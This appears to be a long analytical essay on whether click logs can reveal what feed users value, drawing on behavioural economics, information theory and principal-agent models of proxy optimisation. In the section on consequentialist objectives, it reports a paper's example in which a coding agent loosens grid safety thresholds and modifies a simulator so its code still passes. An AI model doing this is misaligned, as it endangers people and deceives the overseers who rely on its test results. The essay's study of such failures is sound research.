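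Another approach is to correct choices instead of deleting them. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The physician fits a psychological model to the answers, with terms for loss aversion and misweighted probabilities, then resets those terms to the values that the standard theory of rational choice implies and chooses accordingly. This treats the patient's dread of losses as an error, though it might equally be something the patient cares about. Fitting the model to more answers wouldn't settle which it is.

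Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reject all such repairs to choice data in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They hold that economics is about explaining and predicting choices, and that evidence about brains or feelings can't refute its models. In their view, economists who say that a policy raises someone's welfare mean only that the person would choose it. This position is coherent and suits much of what economists do, but it doesn't help a platform that wants users to be glad they came. Such a platform needs to find out whether users' choices make them better off, and this definition of welfare assumes that they do.

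Gul and Pesendorfer's earlier theory of temptation is more useful here because it shows how much more choices can reveal when they include choices between menus. Someone who prefers a menu without crisps to the same menu with crisps added shows, by that choice alone, that crisps tempt her. The owner of the smart pantry did something similar by keeping only small bags of Doritos in the house. A system that took account of how she had shopped, as well as what she ate, would have had some reason not to order the large ones.

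Kleinberg et al. want designers to model the mind explicitly. They define an *inversion problem* as one whose goal involves a mental state that the data don't measure directly, so the designer has to infer it from behaviour. In one of their examples, an imaginary robot umpire learns baseball's strike zone from human umpires' calls. The rule book defines a rectangle, but the umpires' calls form an irregular oval that is shorter and wider, and the robot would learn the oval. Anyone can detect this error by checking the rule book, but a platform has no equivalent reference for what a reader wants.

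Inversion is also different from balancing several goals. A formula like X's, which weighs likes against blocks and reports, combines many predictions of behaviour, but that doesn't solve the problem if the real goal is not among the things it predicts.

Predicting people's choices accurately may not reveal what they value. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) report that an unconstrained neural network predicted people's choices on more than 10,000 pairs of gambles better than every existing psychological theory. A mixture of the classic theories then did equally well with less data. The classic theories contain an explicit term for how much people value each sum of money, and the unconstrained network doesn't, but accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either model.

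Kleinberg et al. admit that they know of no formal technique that combines psychology and machine learning as they want, and that most psychological models predict the direction of an effect but not its size. They think imperfect inversion would still be useful. A designer could attach a "psychological uncertainty interval" to each inference. For a pantry, the designer could then treat fruit purchases as evidence of what the user wants, but consider more than one explanation for Doritos purchases.

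*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the inversion problem as a reason to infer motives instead of habits. Its system uses a language model to group observations of a person's computer use, propose explanations for them, and then group those explanations. One example is that a user prefers a certain writing program because it reinforces her identity as a "serious" academic. This is more interesting than noting that she uses the program to write a paper, but easier to get wrong. On a scale from −3 to 3, the system's inferences averaged 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for an existing method, but they scored lower for accuracy, at 1.30 compared with 1.72. In a second test, with 12 participants, actions based on the inferences scored significantly better at addressing people's underlying needs. Both tests relied on ratings as well as observed behaviour, as the theorem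 would suggest.

### Whether there is a true preference to find

Deleting or correcting bad choices makes most sense if an undistorted preference lies behind them. Infante and colleagues call this approach *preference purification* and argue that it models a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychology explains the shell, but nobody explains how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

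Infante and colleagues start with a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever is displayed prominently. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein want managers to arrange the food so that customers end up better off by their own judgement. They describe bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but is otherwise just like an ordinary customer named Joe. They ask whether the position of the cream cake would still affect his choice.

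SuperReasoner's choice would probably still depend on how the cake is displayed. He knows everything about the cake's ingredients and its effect on his arteries, but seeing a cake can make a person want it without any error of reasoning. If his choices still vary with the display, removing the errors has not left a single set of true preferences. Infante and colleagues conclude that blaming such choices on bad reasoning is a fundamental misconception.

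They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because prices can be ranked objectively. No such ranking exists for an apple and a Mars bar. Feeds seem to contain both kinds of choice. A reader who clicks because she believes a headline about an actor's death, then finds that he is alive, has made a mistake by any standard she would accept. If the headline is lurid but accurate, it is much less clear what the mistake would be.

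Defenders of purification have replied that it doesn't need an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* bases its defence on structural rationality, roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how the person reasons. Purified preferences would then be a standard for the whole person. This avoids the inner agent, but clashing attitudes can usually be made to fit in more than one way, and someone still has to choose between them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *On the Econ within* that Hausman, whom they had criticised alongside the behavioural economists, does not fully endorse purification. Sugden's own remedy is more radical. Collins explains in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which roughly means asking what arrangements people could agree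 to instead of what would maximise their welfare.

If the critics are right, it is misleading to say that clicks miss a user's "true" utility, because that implies she has a correct figure in her head that better instruments would find. Kleinberg et al. partly concede this. In a note, they define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they doubt that anyone can measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". In their session model, too, they only stipulate that the forward-looking self's preferences are the ones that count.

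The claim that clicks cannot show what users value holds if we specify a standard of value, such as what a user would say about her evening the next morning. Her clicks do not determine that judgment, because two people can click on the same things and judge their evenings differently the next day. This argument does not require assuming that each user has an inner agent with true preferences.

Anyone who judges an evening's choices by what users say about them at breakfast still has to explain why breakfast is the right time to ask. Infante and colleagues point out that a small child's wish for chocolate is a real desire for a real pleasure, so a parent who limits it isn't correcting a mistake. Likewise, an adult who meant to be asleep but spent an hour laughing at videos may have rated the evening higher at the time than she does the next morning.

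Considered judgements are unstable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values, and Infante and colleagues note that people's satisfaction with their lives depends on what they are thinking about at the time. If a reader's judgement of her evening changes with the wording of the question, there may be no fact about the evening that her clicks fail to show. But a helper that has only her clicks is missing something definite if she gives the same judgement however and whenever anyone asks.

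## How much information clicks can carry

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures how much information a signal can carry and how much of that information bears on a particular question. We can use it to check whether a large platform's many recorded clicks contain enough information to show what its users value.

*Entropy* is uncertainty measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of it. If 1,024 possibilities are equally likely, the uncertainty is 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the field will find the right one. For an event with probability a, the formula is

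H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

Lopsided events have less entropy than a fair coin toss. If someone clicks on 5% of the posts a feed shows her, each showing (an *impression*) has an entropy of only 0.286 bits, because always guessing "no click" will be right 19 times out of 20.

*Mutual information* is how much seeing one thing reduces, on average, uncertainty about another. It can't exceed the entropy of the thing seen. So at a 5% click rate, one impression carries at most 0.286 bits about anything, including what the user values, and 20 independent impressions carry at most 5.7 bits.

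Clicks reach that ceiling only if a user's type fully determines which posts she clicks. Usually chance also plays a large part. If half of all users click with probability 2% and the other half with probability 8%, one impression provides about 0.015 bits of information on which half a user belongs to, roughly a twentieth of the ceiling.

### From bits to wrong guesses

Platforms run clicks through elaborate models before using them, but even the best model's output carries no more information about the user than the log it was computed from. This result is called the *data processing inequality*. A platform can use other data, such as survey answers, to help interpret the log, but then the inequality applies to the log and the other data together.

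Processing can lose information. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with three items, which we can think of as stories worth 2, 1 and 0 to readers. In every pairing, most readers choose the better story, but the middle story beats the worst by a much wider margin than the best story beats either, because the difference between the middle and worst stories is easier to notice. The usual method of turning such comparisons into scores then ranks the middle story first, even with unlimited data, whereas counting how many pairings each story wins would give the right order.

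*Fano's inequality* converts missing information into a minimum rate of error. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it by splitting the uncertainty left after a guess into two parts. There is the question of whether the guess is right, which is worth at most one bit, and if it is wrong, there is the question of which other possibility is true. With M equally likely possibilities and I bits of information, it follows that

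probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely kinds of user, and the platform shows one user 20 posts at a click rate of 5%. Her clicks provide at most 5.7 of the 10 bits needed to identify her kind, so any guess about it will be wrong at least 33% of the time. These limits still hold if the platform chooses each post based on her earlier clicks, as long as the click rate stays at 5%.

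But the bound shrinks as the log grows. It is 18% at 25 impressions and gone by 32, which might take a few minutes of scrolling. The guess can still be wrong after the bound disappears. If each impression carried only 0.015 bits, the bound would last for about 600 impressions, but a regular user of a feed would soon supply those too.

A helper also rarely needs to know exactly which of 1,024 kinds of user it is serving. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the inequality for guesses that only have to be close. If any of 32 similar kinds is close enough, the relevant uncertainty falls from 10 bits to 5, and the bound falls to zero after 14 impressions at the maximum rate.

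Extra impressions help only while their outcomes are uncertain. Once the smart pantry can predict with near certainty that its owner will finish the Doritos, another finished bag adds almost no information. *Deviation-Based Learning* studies a related problem, using the example of a navigation app that has traffic data but lacks local drivers' knowledge of which roads are dangerous. When a driver ignores a recommended route, the app can learn something about the road. But once its recommendations are fairly good, drivers follow them blindly, and the number of drivers needed for each further improvement grows exponentially.

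The paper's remedy is for the app to show drivers when two routes look about equally good and let them choose. In one simulation, this cut the total loss to drivers by 99%. The model assumes that drivers are rational experts, so their choices reflect what they know. A feed could likewise let users choose more often between posts that look about equally good, but their clicks could still reveal only which posts they find hard to resist.

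### A channel that carries nothing about the question

A *channel* is the route by which information about utility reaches a helper. A narrow channel carries information slowly, so a helper can still learn a lot from it given enough time, but waiting doesn't help if the information is about something other than utility.

Ruth and Colin are an extreme example of this because their session lengths follow the same distribution although their utilities differ. The length of one session has an entropy of about 3.6 bits, more than twelve times that of an impression at a 5% click rate, and the lengths of twenty independent sessions have about 71 bits. Yet they give no information about whether the user is Ruth or Colin. If both are equally likely, any guess has a one-half chance of being wrong, however many sessions the platform observes.

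Suppose the helper can ask a yes-or-no question that would tell them apart, and the user answers it correctly 80% of the time. One answer carries 0.278 bits, slightly less than the most an impression could carry. If the errors are independent and the helper goes with the majority, it is wrong 20% of the time after one answer, 10.4% after three, 5.8% after five and 2.0% after nine. Real questions take up users' attention and have their own biases, but repeated answers to even this unreliable question soon distinguish them better than any number of session lengths.

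A channel can also be free of noise and still uninformative. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in some settings, even people who make no errors when comparing short stretches of behaviour will give the same answers under two reward functions that call for different behaviour.

Xing's model covers the cases in between. Apart from any habitual bias towards one option, it is the Boltzmann model of imperfect choice, except that β measures how closely a reader attends to the difference between two stories and can vary from one comparison to the next. If β is zero, she is equally likely to choose either story. Her choice then has one bit of entropy, the most a yes-or-no signal can have, but carries no information about the stories.

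When β is small but positive, the information per choice falls with the square of β. Suppose a helper knows that one of two stories is better by 1 and wants to find out which, with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's formula, it needs at least 4 comparisons if β is 1, and at least 325 if β is 0.1. An even split of choices may therefore mean that the two stories are equally good, or that one is much better but few readers noticed.

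Xing also measured how much information single choices carry, using an existing set of 31,854 trials in which 25 people looked at two rotated bars and picked the one closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. The time taken to choose carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, some 350 times as much. These judgements had a correct answer, so the figures may not apply to tastes. But they show that a signal can be fairly informative about one question and almost useless for a very similar-sounding one.

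### When one signal is better for every decision

Counting bits therefore isn't enough to rank two signals. In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell showed when one signal is at least as good as another for every decision, whatever the decision-maker wants. *Orders between channels and implications for partial information decomposition* (2023) explains the condition, which is that the worse signal can be simulated from the better one, adding randomness if necessary. Knowing how many seconds of a 40-second clip somebody watched is at least as good as knowing whether she finished it, because the second fact can be worked out from the first.

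Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked this way. Suppose a user likes either football or cooking, and wants either to stop after ten items or to carry on, with all four combinations equally likely. Her clicks reveal her favourite topic perfectly and nothing else. The helper can instead ask her once whether she wants to stop, and her answer is right 80% of the time.

| | Bits about the user | Right choice of topic | Right choice of when to stop |
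|---|---|---|---|
| Click log | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| One answer | 0.28 | 50% | 80% |

The log carries more than three times as much information, but it does not help decide when to stop. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) makes the general point that the amount of information matters less than how much of it is relevant to the decision. A helper with both signals can do at least as well as with either alone, because it can ignore the other.

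Signals that are independent of the quantity in question rank lowest in Blackwell's ordering (*Partial information decomposition*, 2024). Session lengths are such a signal when the task is to tell Ruth from Colin. A platform that wants to learn when people have had enough should therefore prefer even a poor signal about that to a much longer record of what they watched.

### Can more feedback cross the limit?

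*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025), a theoretical preprint by the independent researcher Wenjun Cao, uses Fano's inequality to argue for a lasting limit on what AI systems can learn from human feedback. It reports no experiments. The paper divides feedback into two stages, in which a person's values lead to a judgement and the person then expresses that judgement as a signal, such as a rating. Each stage has a *capacity*, the most information it can pass on. By the data processing inequality, the signal can carry no more information about the person's values than the smaller of the two capacities.

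Cao then considers M equally likely sets of values, each with its own best action. Taking the best action costs at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1, and taking an action suited to different values costs at least ε + Δ. If the two stages together pass on at most C bits, the average loss, or *risk*, is at least

(ε + Δ)(1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M),

or zero if that is negative. This is Fano's inequality with a price on each wrong guess. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound".

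The proof, however, allows only one signal about each target. The learner receives that signal, acts on it and incurs a loss, and every other example in its training data concerns a new target. Under those conditions the conclusion is correct. Training may make the learner very good at interpreting signals, but a single signal still won't carry enough information to fully specify a new target.

A feed or an assistant may serve a person for years and receive many signals about the same values. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts determine which of 1,024 sets of values she has, and each signal contains one answer about each fact, independently correct 80% of the time. One signal carries 2.8 bits. With ε = 0 and Δ = 1, Cao's formula gives a risk of at least 62%. The actual risk is 89%, because the helper must get all ten facts right. If she answers every question five times and the helper uses the majority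 answer to each, the risk falls to 45%. With fifteen answers per question, it falls to about 4%.

More labels can therefore get past the bound when their errors are independent and the values stay fixed. The theorem still holds, because we can treat all fifteen rounds as one large signal, but C then grows with the number of rounds. Xing's version of the inequality explicitly adds up the information from successive labels, so its lower bound on error weakens as labels accumulate.

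Cao also argues that more complex values require more capacity. This also holds for repeated signals, provided C is the information they carry together. With the same ε and Δ, reducing the risk to 10% takes at least 8 bits for 1,024 possible sets of values and at least 17 bits for about a million.

A limit returns if the same error repeats across answers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a user's settled view of what is good for her is wrong, and she reports that view correctly 80% of the time. A single answer then misrepresents her values 32% of the time. A thousand answers would reveal her view almost for certain, but there would still be a 20% chance that it was wrong. Cao's two stages describe this situation well, although the paper excludes it by assuming that the stages are independent from one sample to the next. Whether repetition helps therefore depends on how the errors are structured.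 *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) criticises the common practice of treating errors in human labels as random, and argues that they have a structure that comes from people's judgement and effort.

How much information clicks can carry also depends on how long the thing being inferred stays the same. Someone's taste for football may last for decades, so evidence about it accumulates. Whether she has had enough videos tonight is a new question every night, and a helper trying to answer it is much closer to the waiter's position.

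### Bits in real ratings

Most peer-reviewed work has addressed narrower questions. *A Channel Coding Perspective of Collaborative Filtering* (2009), later published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*, studies the limits of recommending items from users' ratings alone. It tries to predict the ratings themselves, so it doesn't address how well they reflect users' welfare.

*How Many Bits Per Rating* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) estimates how much ratings reveal about preferences. Preferences can't be observed directly, so the paper uses cases where people rated the same item twice. If the two ratings are related only through the underlying preference, the data processing inequality implies that the information they share can't exceed what one rating carries about that preference. In an existing set of repeated ratings, this method gave at least 0.42 bits per rating on a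 two-point scale, 0.83 on a six-point scale and 0.81 on a ten-point scale.

The longer rating scales take more time to use, but the ten-point scale still yielded more information per second than the two-point scale, at 0.19 bits compared with 0.11, according to a rough estimate from two data sets. A six-point rating also carried nearly three times the maximum information an impression can carry at a 5% click rate.

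Kluver and colleagues state that these figures assume that the preference didn't change between the ratings and that nothing other than the preference linked them. If people remembered their first rating and repeated it, the method would count their memory as information about their preferences.

The definition of preference matters even more. Kluver and colleagues define it as a tendency to behave consistently as if one valued something. By that definition, the party guest who eats 30 chips every time has a preference for 30 chips, even if he wishes he had eaten fewer.

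## Optimising an incomplete proxy: the comparison with principals and agents

Employers had to deal with incomplete measures long before platforms did. An employer can count the parts a machinist makes much more easily than she can judge how well he looks after the machine. If she pays him by the part, she may get more parts and a worn-out machine. Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*, and AI researchers have adapted the economic models to study systems that maximise only part of what people value. Much of the mathematics also applies to feeds, but the remedies apply less well, because a worker usually knows things his employer doesn't, whereas a platform lacks information that its users have.

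### Paying for what can be measured

In the simplest model, a worker's output depends on effort and luck, and the employer sees only the output. Paying by output gives the worker a reason to work harder, which a fixed wage does not, but it also makes his pay depend on luck. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives the best compromise for a standard version of this model, which is to pay the worker a share 1/(1 + rσ²c″) of each extra unit of output. Here r is his dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the luck and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome.

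Under Bengt Holmström's *informativeness principle* of 1979, an employer should, roughly, also base a worker's pay on any signal that adds to what she can learn about his effort from his output. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of oil companies. When the oil price rises, nearly all of them do well, whether or not their chief executives are any good, so a chief executive's bonus should take account of how rival firms did. Many bonuses don't, and according to VoxEU, Bertrand and Mullainathan (the latter also a co-author of the session model) blame poor governance at firms with many different shareholders.

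The principle treats signals as evidence about the worker's effort, and assumes the employer already knows what she wants that effort to produce. This limits the support it seems to give for adding survey answers to clicks, even though the answers contain information the clicks don't.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach what the tests covered. One teacher in South Carolina had already gone further and given her geography classes the answers to a state test.

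In the model, a worker divides his attention among tasks, so a reward for one task draws attention away from the others. Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. A bonus would lead him to put all his attention into finishing on time. Without one, he has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide his attention as the homeowner asks. This assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay because they take some pleasure in it.

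Employers can also change how they divide tasks among workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers do best by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the others to someone else. A platform might similarly use clicks to judge whether a search found the page someone was looking for, but use something else to decide how long a feed should run.

### How much a distorted measure can deliver

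In 1975 Steven Kerr published the article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Gibbons adds later cases, including Sears, which paid mechanics a commission on repairs until 1992. The mechanics had been misleading customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) uses two numbers to describe a performance measure. Risk reflects how noisy the measure is, and distortion reflects how far it rewards the wrong mix of activities.

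Gibbons sets out a simple version without risk. An agent puts efforts a₁ and a₂ into two activities, at a cost to himself of ½(a₁² + a₂²). The efforts are worth f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ to the principal, but she can measure only g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, and she pays a bonus of b per unit of this measure.

The agent increases each effort until a little more would cost him as much as it earns, which gives a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. The surplus, meaning the value of the work minus the cost of the effort, is then

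S(b) = b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − ½b²(g₁² + g₂²).

This is largest when b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)/(g₁² + g₂²), and the surplus is then

(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)² / 2(g₁² + g₂²).

If the principal could control the efforts directly, she would set them to f₁ and f₂ and get the *first-best* surplus of ½(f₁² + f₂²). Dividing the best surplus attainable with the measure by the first-best gives

(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)² / (f₁² + f₂²)(g₁² + g₂²) = cos²θ,

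where θ is the angle between f and g when we draw them as arrows. If the arrows point the same way, the measure can deliver everything. At 30 degrees apart it can deliver 75% of the first-best, at 60 degrees 25%, and at a right angle nothing.

Suppose both activities are equally valuable, so f = (1, 1), but the measure captures only one of them, so g = (1, 0). The angle between f and g is 45 degrees, and the first-best surplus is 1.

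| Bonus b | Measured performance | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.5 |

The best bonus achieves half of the possible gain. Doubling it doubles measured performance but eliminates the gain, because the agent does too much of the measured activity and still none of the unmeasured one. An employer who looked only at measured performance, in the middle column, would keep raising the bonus.

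Combining several measures helps only if together they cover what matters. If three activities are equally valuable and every available measure omits the third, no weighting of them can achieve more than two thirds of the first-best.

A measure can be highly correlated with value and still be a bad target. Gibbons credits Baker with clearing up this confusion and gives the example of a division's earnings and its firm's share price. Both rise and fall with the business cycle, so they may be highly correlated, but managers paid on earnings will neglect the long term.

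The same could happen with watch time. People on holiday may watch more and enjoy it more, so a company could find that watch time and survey answers rise together even if its engineers' changes to the feed affect only watch time. To find out whether those changes also affect the survey answers, the company would have to change the feed and measure both.

### An objective that leaves things out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a system that optimises without pay or effort. A person cares about several attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, and limited resources force trade-offs between them.

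Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue (in effect watch time or clicks), engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The designers can measure revenue easily and quality with some difficulty, so they tell the system to maximise the sum of those two.

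Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the feed begins with plenty of diversity and well-being. With invented starting values, the system might take this path:

| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part-way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and utility rise together, because the feed starts with less revenue and quality than is optimal. Utility reaches its maximum of 20 at the balanced allocation. After that the proxy keeps rising while utility falls, eventually below its starting level. A team that checked the proxy against utility during the first half of this path would find that the proxy worked well.

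Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem explains the zeros in the last row. If the system converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. This needn't be a disaster, since the final utility in the example is still 71% of the maximum.

Their second theorem shows when optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push utility below any given level, however low. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and, loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to each attribute are one way to satisfy the second condition. The result holds whichever attributes the designers choose and whatever method the system uses to optimise.

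The proviso about how far attributes can fall is important. In the feed example, removing the floor at zero wouldn't make the outcome worse. The squares of negative numbers are positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

Losses can be unlimited only if lowering an attribute keeps freeing resources, however low it already is. Suppose the world has one measured attribute m and one omitted attribute o, and the system can always trade a unit of one for a unit of the other. Let utility be −e^(−m) − e^(−o), so that each further unit lost hurts more than the last. At m = o = 0, utility is −2, the highest the system can reach. If o can fall no lower than −1, maximising m reduces utility to about −3.1. If the lower limit is −3, utility falls to about −20, and if it is −5, to about −148.

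Much of the harm a feed can do to its users is limited. An evening has only so many hours, and in the session model users stop visiting once a visit is no longer worth it, as long as they predict its value correctly. These limits may protect community well-being less, since someone who deletes the app still lives among people who use it. But we can't use the theorem to determine how far any real attribute could fall.

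### Restraining the system or revising its goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the system from changing anything its objective omits, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. But this can prevent improvement. At the start of the example, with diversity and well-being fixed at 7, the total of revenue and quality can't rise, so utility would stay at 16. Forbidding changes is also difficult in practice, because the system would have to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed for it.

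The other remedy is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. The designer starts with the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the most *sensitive* ones. In the feed example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), which is 0.5 for revenue and quality at the start and about 0.07 for the other two. The designer should therefore maximise revenue and quality at first, and stop when all four attributes reach 5. This works if the system moves slowly enough for people to react and doesn't waste the resources it takes from the omitted attributes. If it might waste those resources, the only instruction that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

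Combining the remedies works better. In each round, the designer lets the system trade the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and holds everything else fixed. The feed could first trade revenue against diversity, moving both to 5, and then do the same with quality and well-being. It would reach the full 20 in two rounds.

Companies do revise their proxies, as YouTube did when it replaced clicks with watch time. But a designer who follows this procedure must know what is happening to the omitted attributes and how much people care about them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's designer knows both and merely can't write everything down in advance. A platform with only a click log can't tell when to stop, because it sees only the proxy column of the table, not the utility column.

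### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how many bits of information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable system can safely maximise it. They consider objectives that score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them.

They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that moves its joints at random will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and the result would probably be terrible. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two cases. Avoiding it takes at least

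D/p bits.

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable system could bring about any particular outcome. D is an information-theoretic measure of how far the threshold lies above what pursuing a random goal would achieve. If the threshold is 0.5 and a random goal would achieve at most 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits about people's preferences.

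We divide by p because the designer has to provide a long list of safe outcomes. If the designer named only one, the system probably couldn't bring it about.

The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. But someone who regrets an hour of gambling videos will probably regret another. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that generalising within these groups is unlikely to make the number of bits manageable. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

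The result also applies less obviously to feeds than to systems with more freedom to act. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent manages an electricity grid's software, and its objective counts outages and simulator test results. The agent reduces outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. A program that puts 500 posts in order has far fewer options.

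Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging theorem, Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, some proxy containing very little information about people's preferences can improve on the starting point, provided the system optimises it weakly enough and stays close to its default behaviour. The bonus table has the same pattern, with a gain at a strength of 1 and none at 2. A feed could apply this by making only small changes to a chronological order. The theorem shows that a suitable strength exists for some proxy, but a platform would need to know something about utility to find it.

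### When the principal has the private information

In most textbook cases, the agent knows more than the principal. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, gives the example of a mechanic who tells a customer that several parts of her car need replacing. She knows she wants a working car at a fair price, but can't tell whether he is right. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) keeps this arrangement in a new model of a company with two activities, one harder to measure than the other. The manager privately observes how productive each is.

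With a feed, the principal has the private information. The user knows whether she wanted the last video, or is at least better placed to work it out, and a well-meaning platform has no competing interest. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if principal and agent share the same objective, they can reach the best possible outcome without incentive pay. That is correct if the agent knows the objective, but the party host wants exactly what the guest wants and still doesn't know whether to refill the bowl.

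LaCroix argues that conflicting values are neither sufficient nor necessary for a principal-agent problem. They aren't sufficient because a principal who knew everything the agent knew could write a contract that controlled the agent perfectly. They aren't necessary because people who want the same thing can fail to coordinate. Suppose the principal picks one of ten numbers and both players win a prize if the agent guesses it. The agent will be right 10% of the time. He would guess better if the principal told him the number, but not if the prize were larger.

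LaCroix concludes that aligning AI systems with human values has the same formal structure as the economists' principal-agent problem, because both arise from unequal information. He adds that the solutions may differ. For a feed, it matters a great deal which side lacks the information, as we can see by returning to Baker's model.

Suppose engineers can find better videos or make autoplay harder to resist, and session length responds equally to both, so g = (1, 1). One user benefits equally from both changes, so f = (1, 1). Another benefits from the better videos but is harmed just as much by the autoplay, so f = (1, −1). With a bonus of 1, the engineers do the same work for both users, and session length rises by 2 for each. The surplus is 1 for the first user and −1 for the second. The textbook principal knows f and would set the bonus at 1 for the first user and 0 for the second. A platform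 that has only the session lengths can't tell which kind of user it has.

The fixed wage also works less well as a remedy here. A teacher on a fixed salary can follow her own idea of good teaching, but a ranking program has no such idea, so weakening its objective leaves whatever ordering its designers chose as the default.

### What the user can tell the helper

The user has this information and could tell the helper, but Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how a conflict of interest limits what she can convey. In their model of *cheap talk*, an informed person sends a message that nobody can check and that carries no direct penalty, and someone else then chooses an action.

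Suppose a user wants to spend between 0 and 60 minutes on an app tonight, with every length equally likely as far as the platform knows. The platform controls how long the session lasts and wants it to run 6 minutes longer than she does. Each side wants to minimise the squared difference between the session's length and its own ideal. If she names an exact time, the platform will add 6 minutes, so she has a reason to name a shorter time, and the platform has a reason not to believe her. She can credibly tell it only whether she wants more or less than 42 minutes. The platform then gives her 57 minutes if she says more and 27 if she says less. If she wants exactly 42, both are wrong by 15 minutes, so she has no reason to prefer either message. If the platform wanted 15 extra minutes or more, she couldn't credibly tell it anything.

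If the platform wants what the user wants, she can state the exact time and it can believe her. Good intentions therefore remove one obstacle to learning what she values, but they don't help if she misjudges what is good for her or if her message is a click made on impulse. In that case the conflict is between her two selves, and the platform learns mostly about the impulsive one.

Even a user who can speak honestly can't describe every situation in advance. Economists call an agreement that leaves some situations out an *incomplete contract*. In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared AI objectives to these contracts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell include mistakes, the effort of thinking terms through, the cost of drafting them, and the difficulty of enforcement among the reasons contracts are incomplete. Designers leave things out of objectives for similar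 reasons.

People manage with incomplete contracts partly because shared norms and courts fill the gaps. If an employer asks a worker to carry boxes across a room as quickly as possible, the worker knows without being told that he shouldn't knock over a vase on the way. A robot rewarded only for speed lacks that understanding unless someone supplies it.

Firms also use judgement to fill gaps in what they measure. Gibbons describes Lincoln Electric, which pays workers by the piece but bases about half of their pay on a supervisor's view of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. This works because the supervisor sees things that the formula omits. A user can likewise recognise a wasted evening that she couldn't have defined beforehand, but the platform would need a way to get her assessment.

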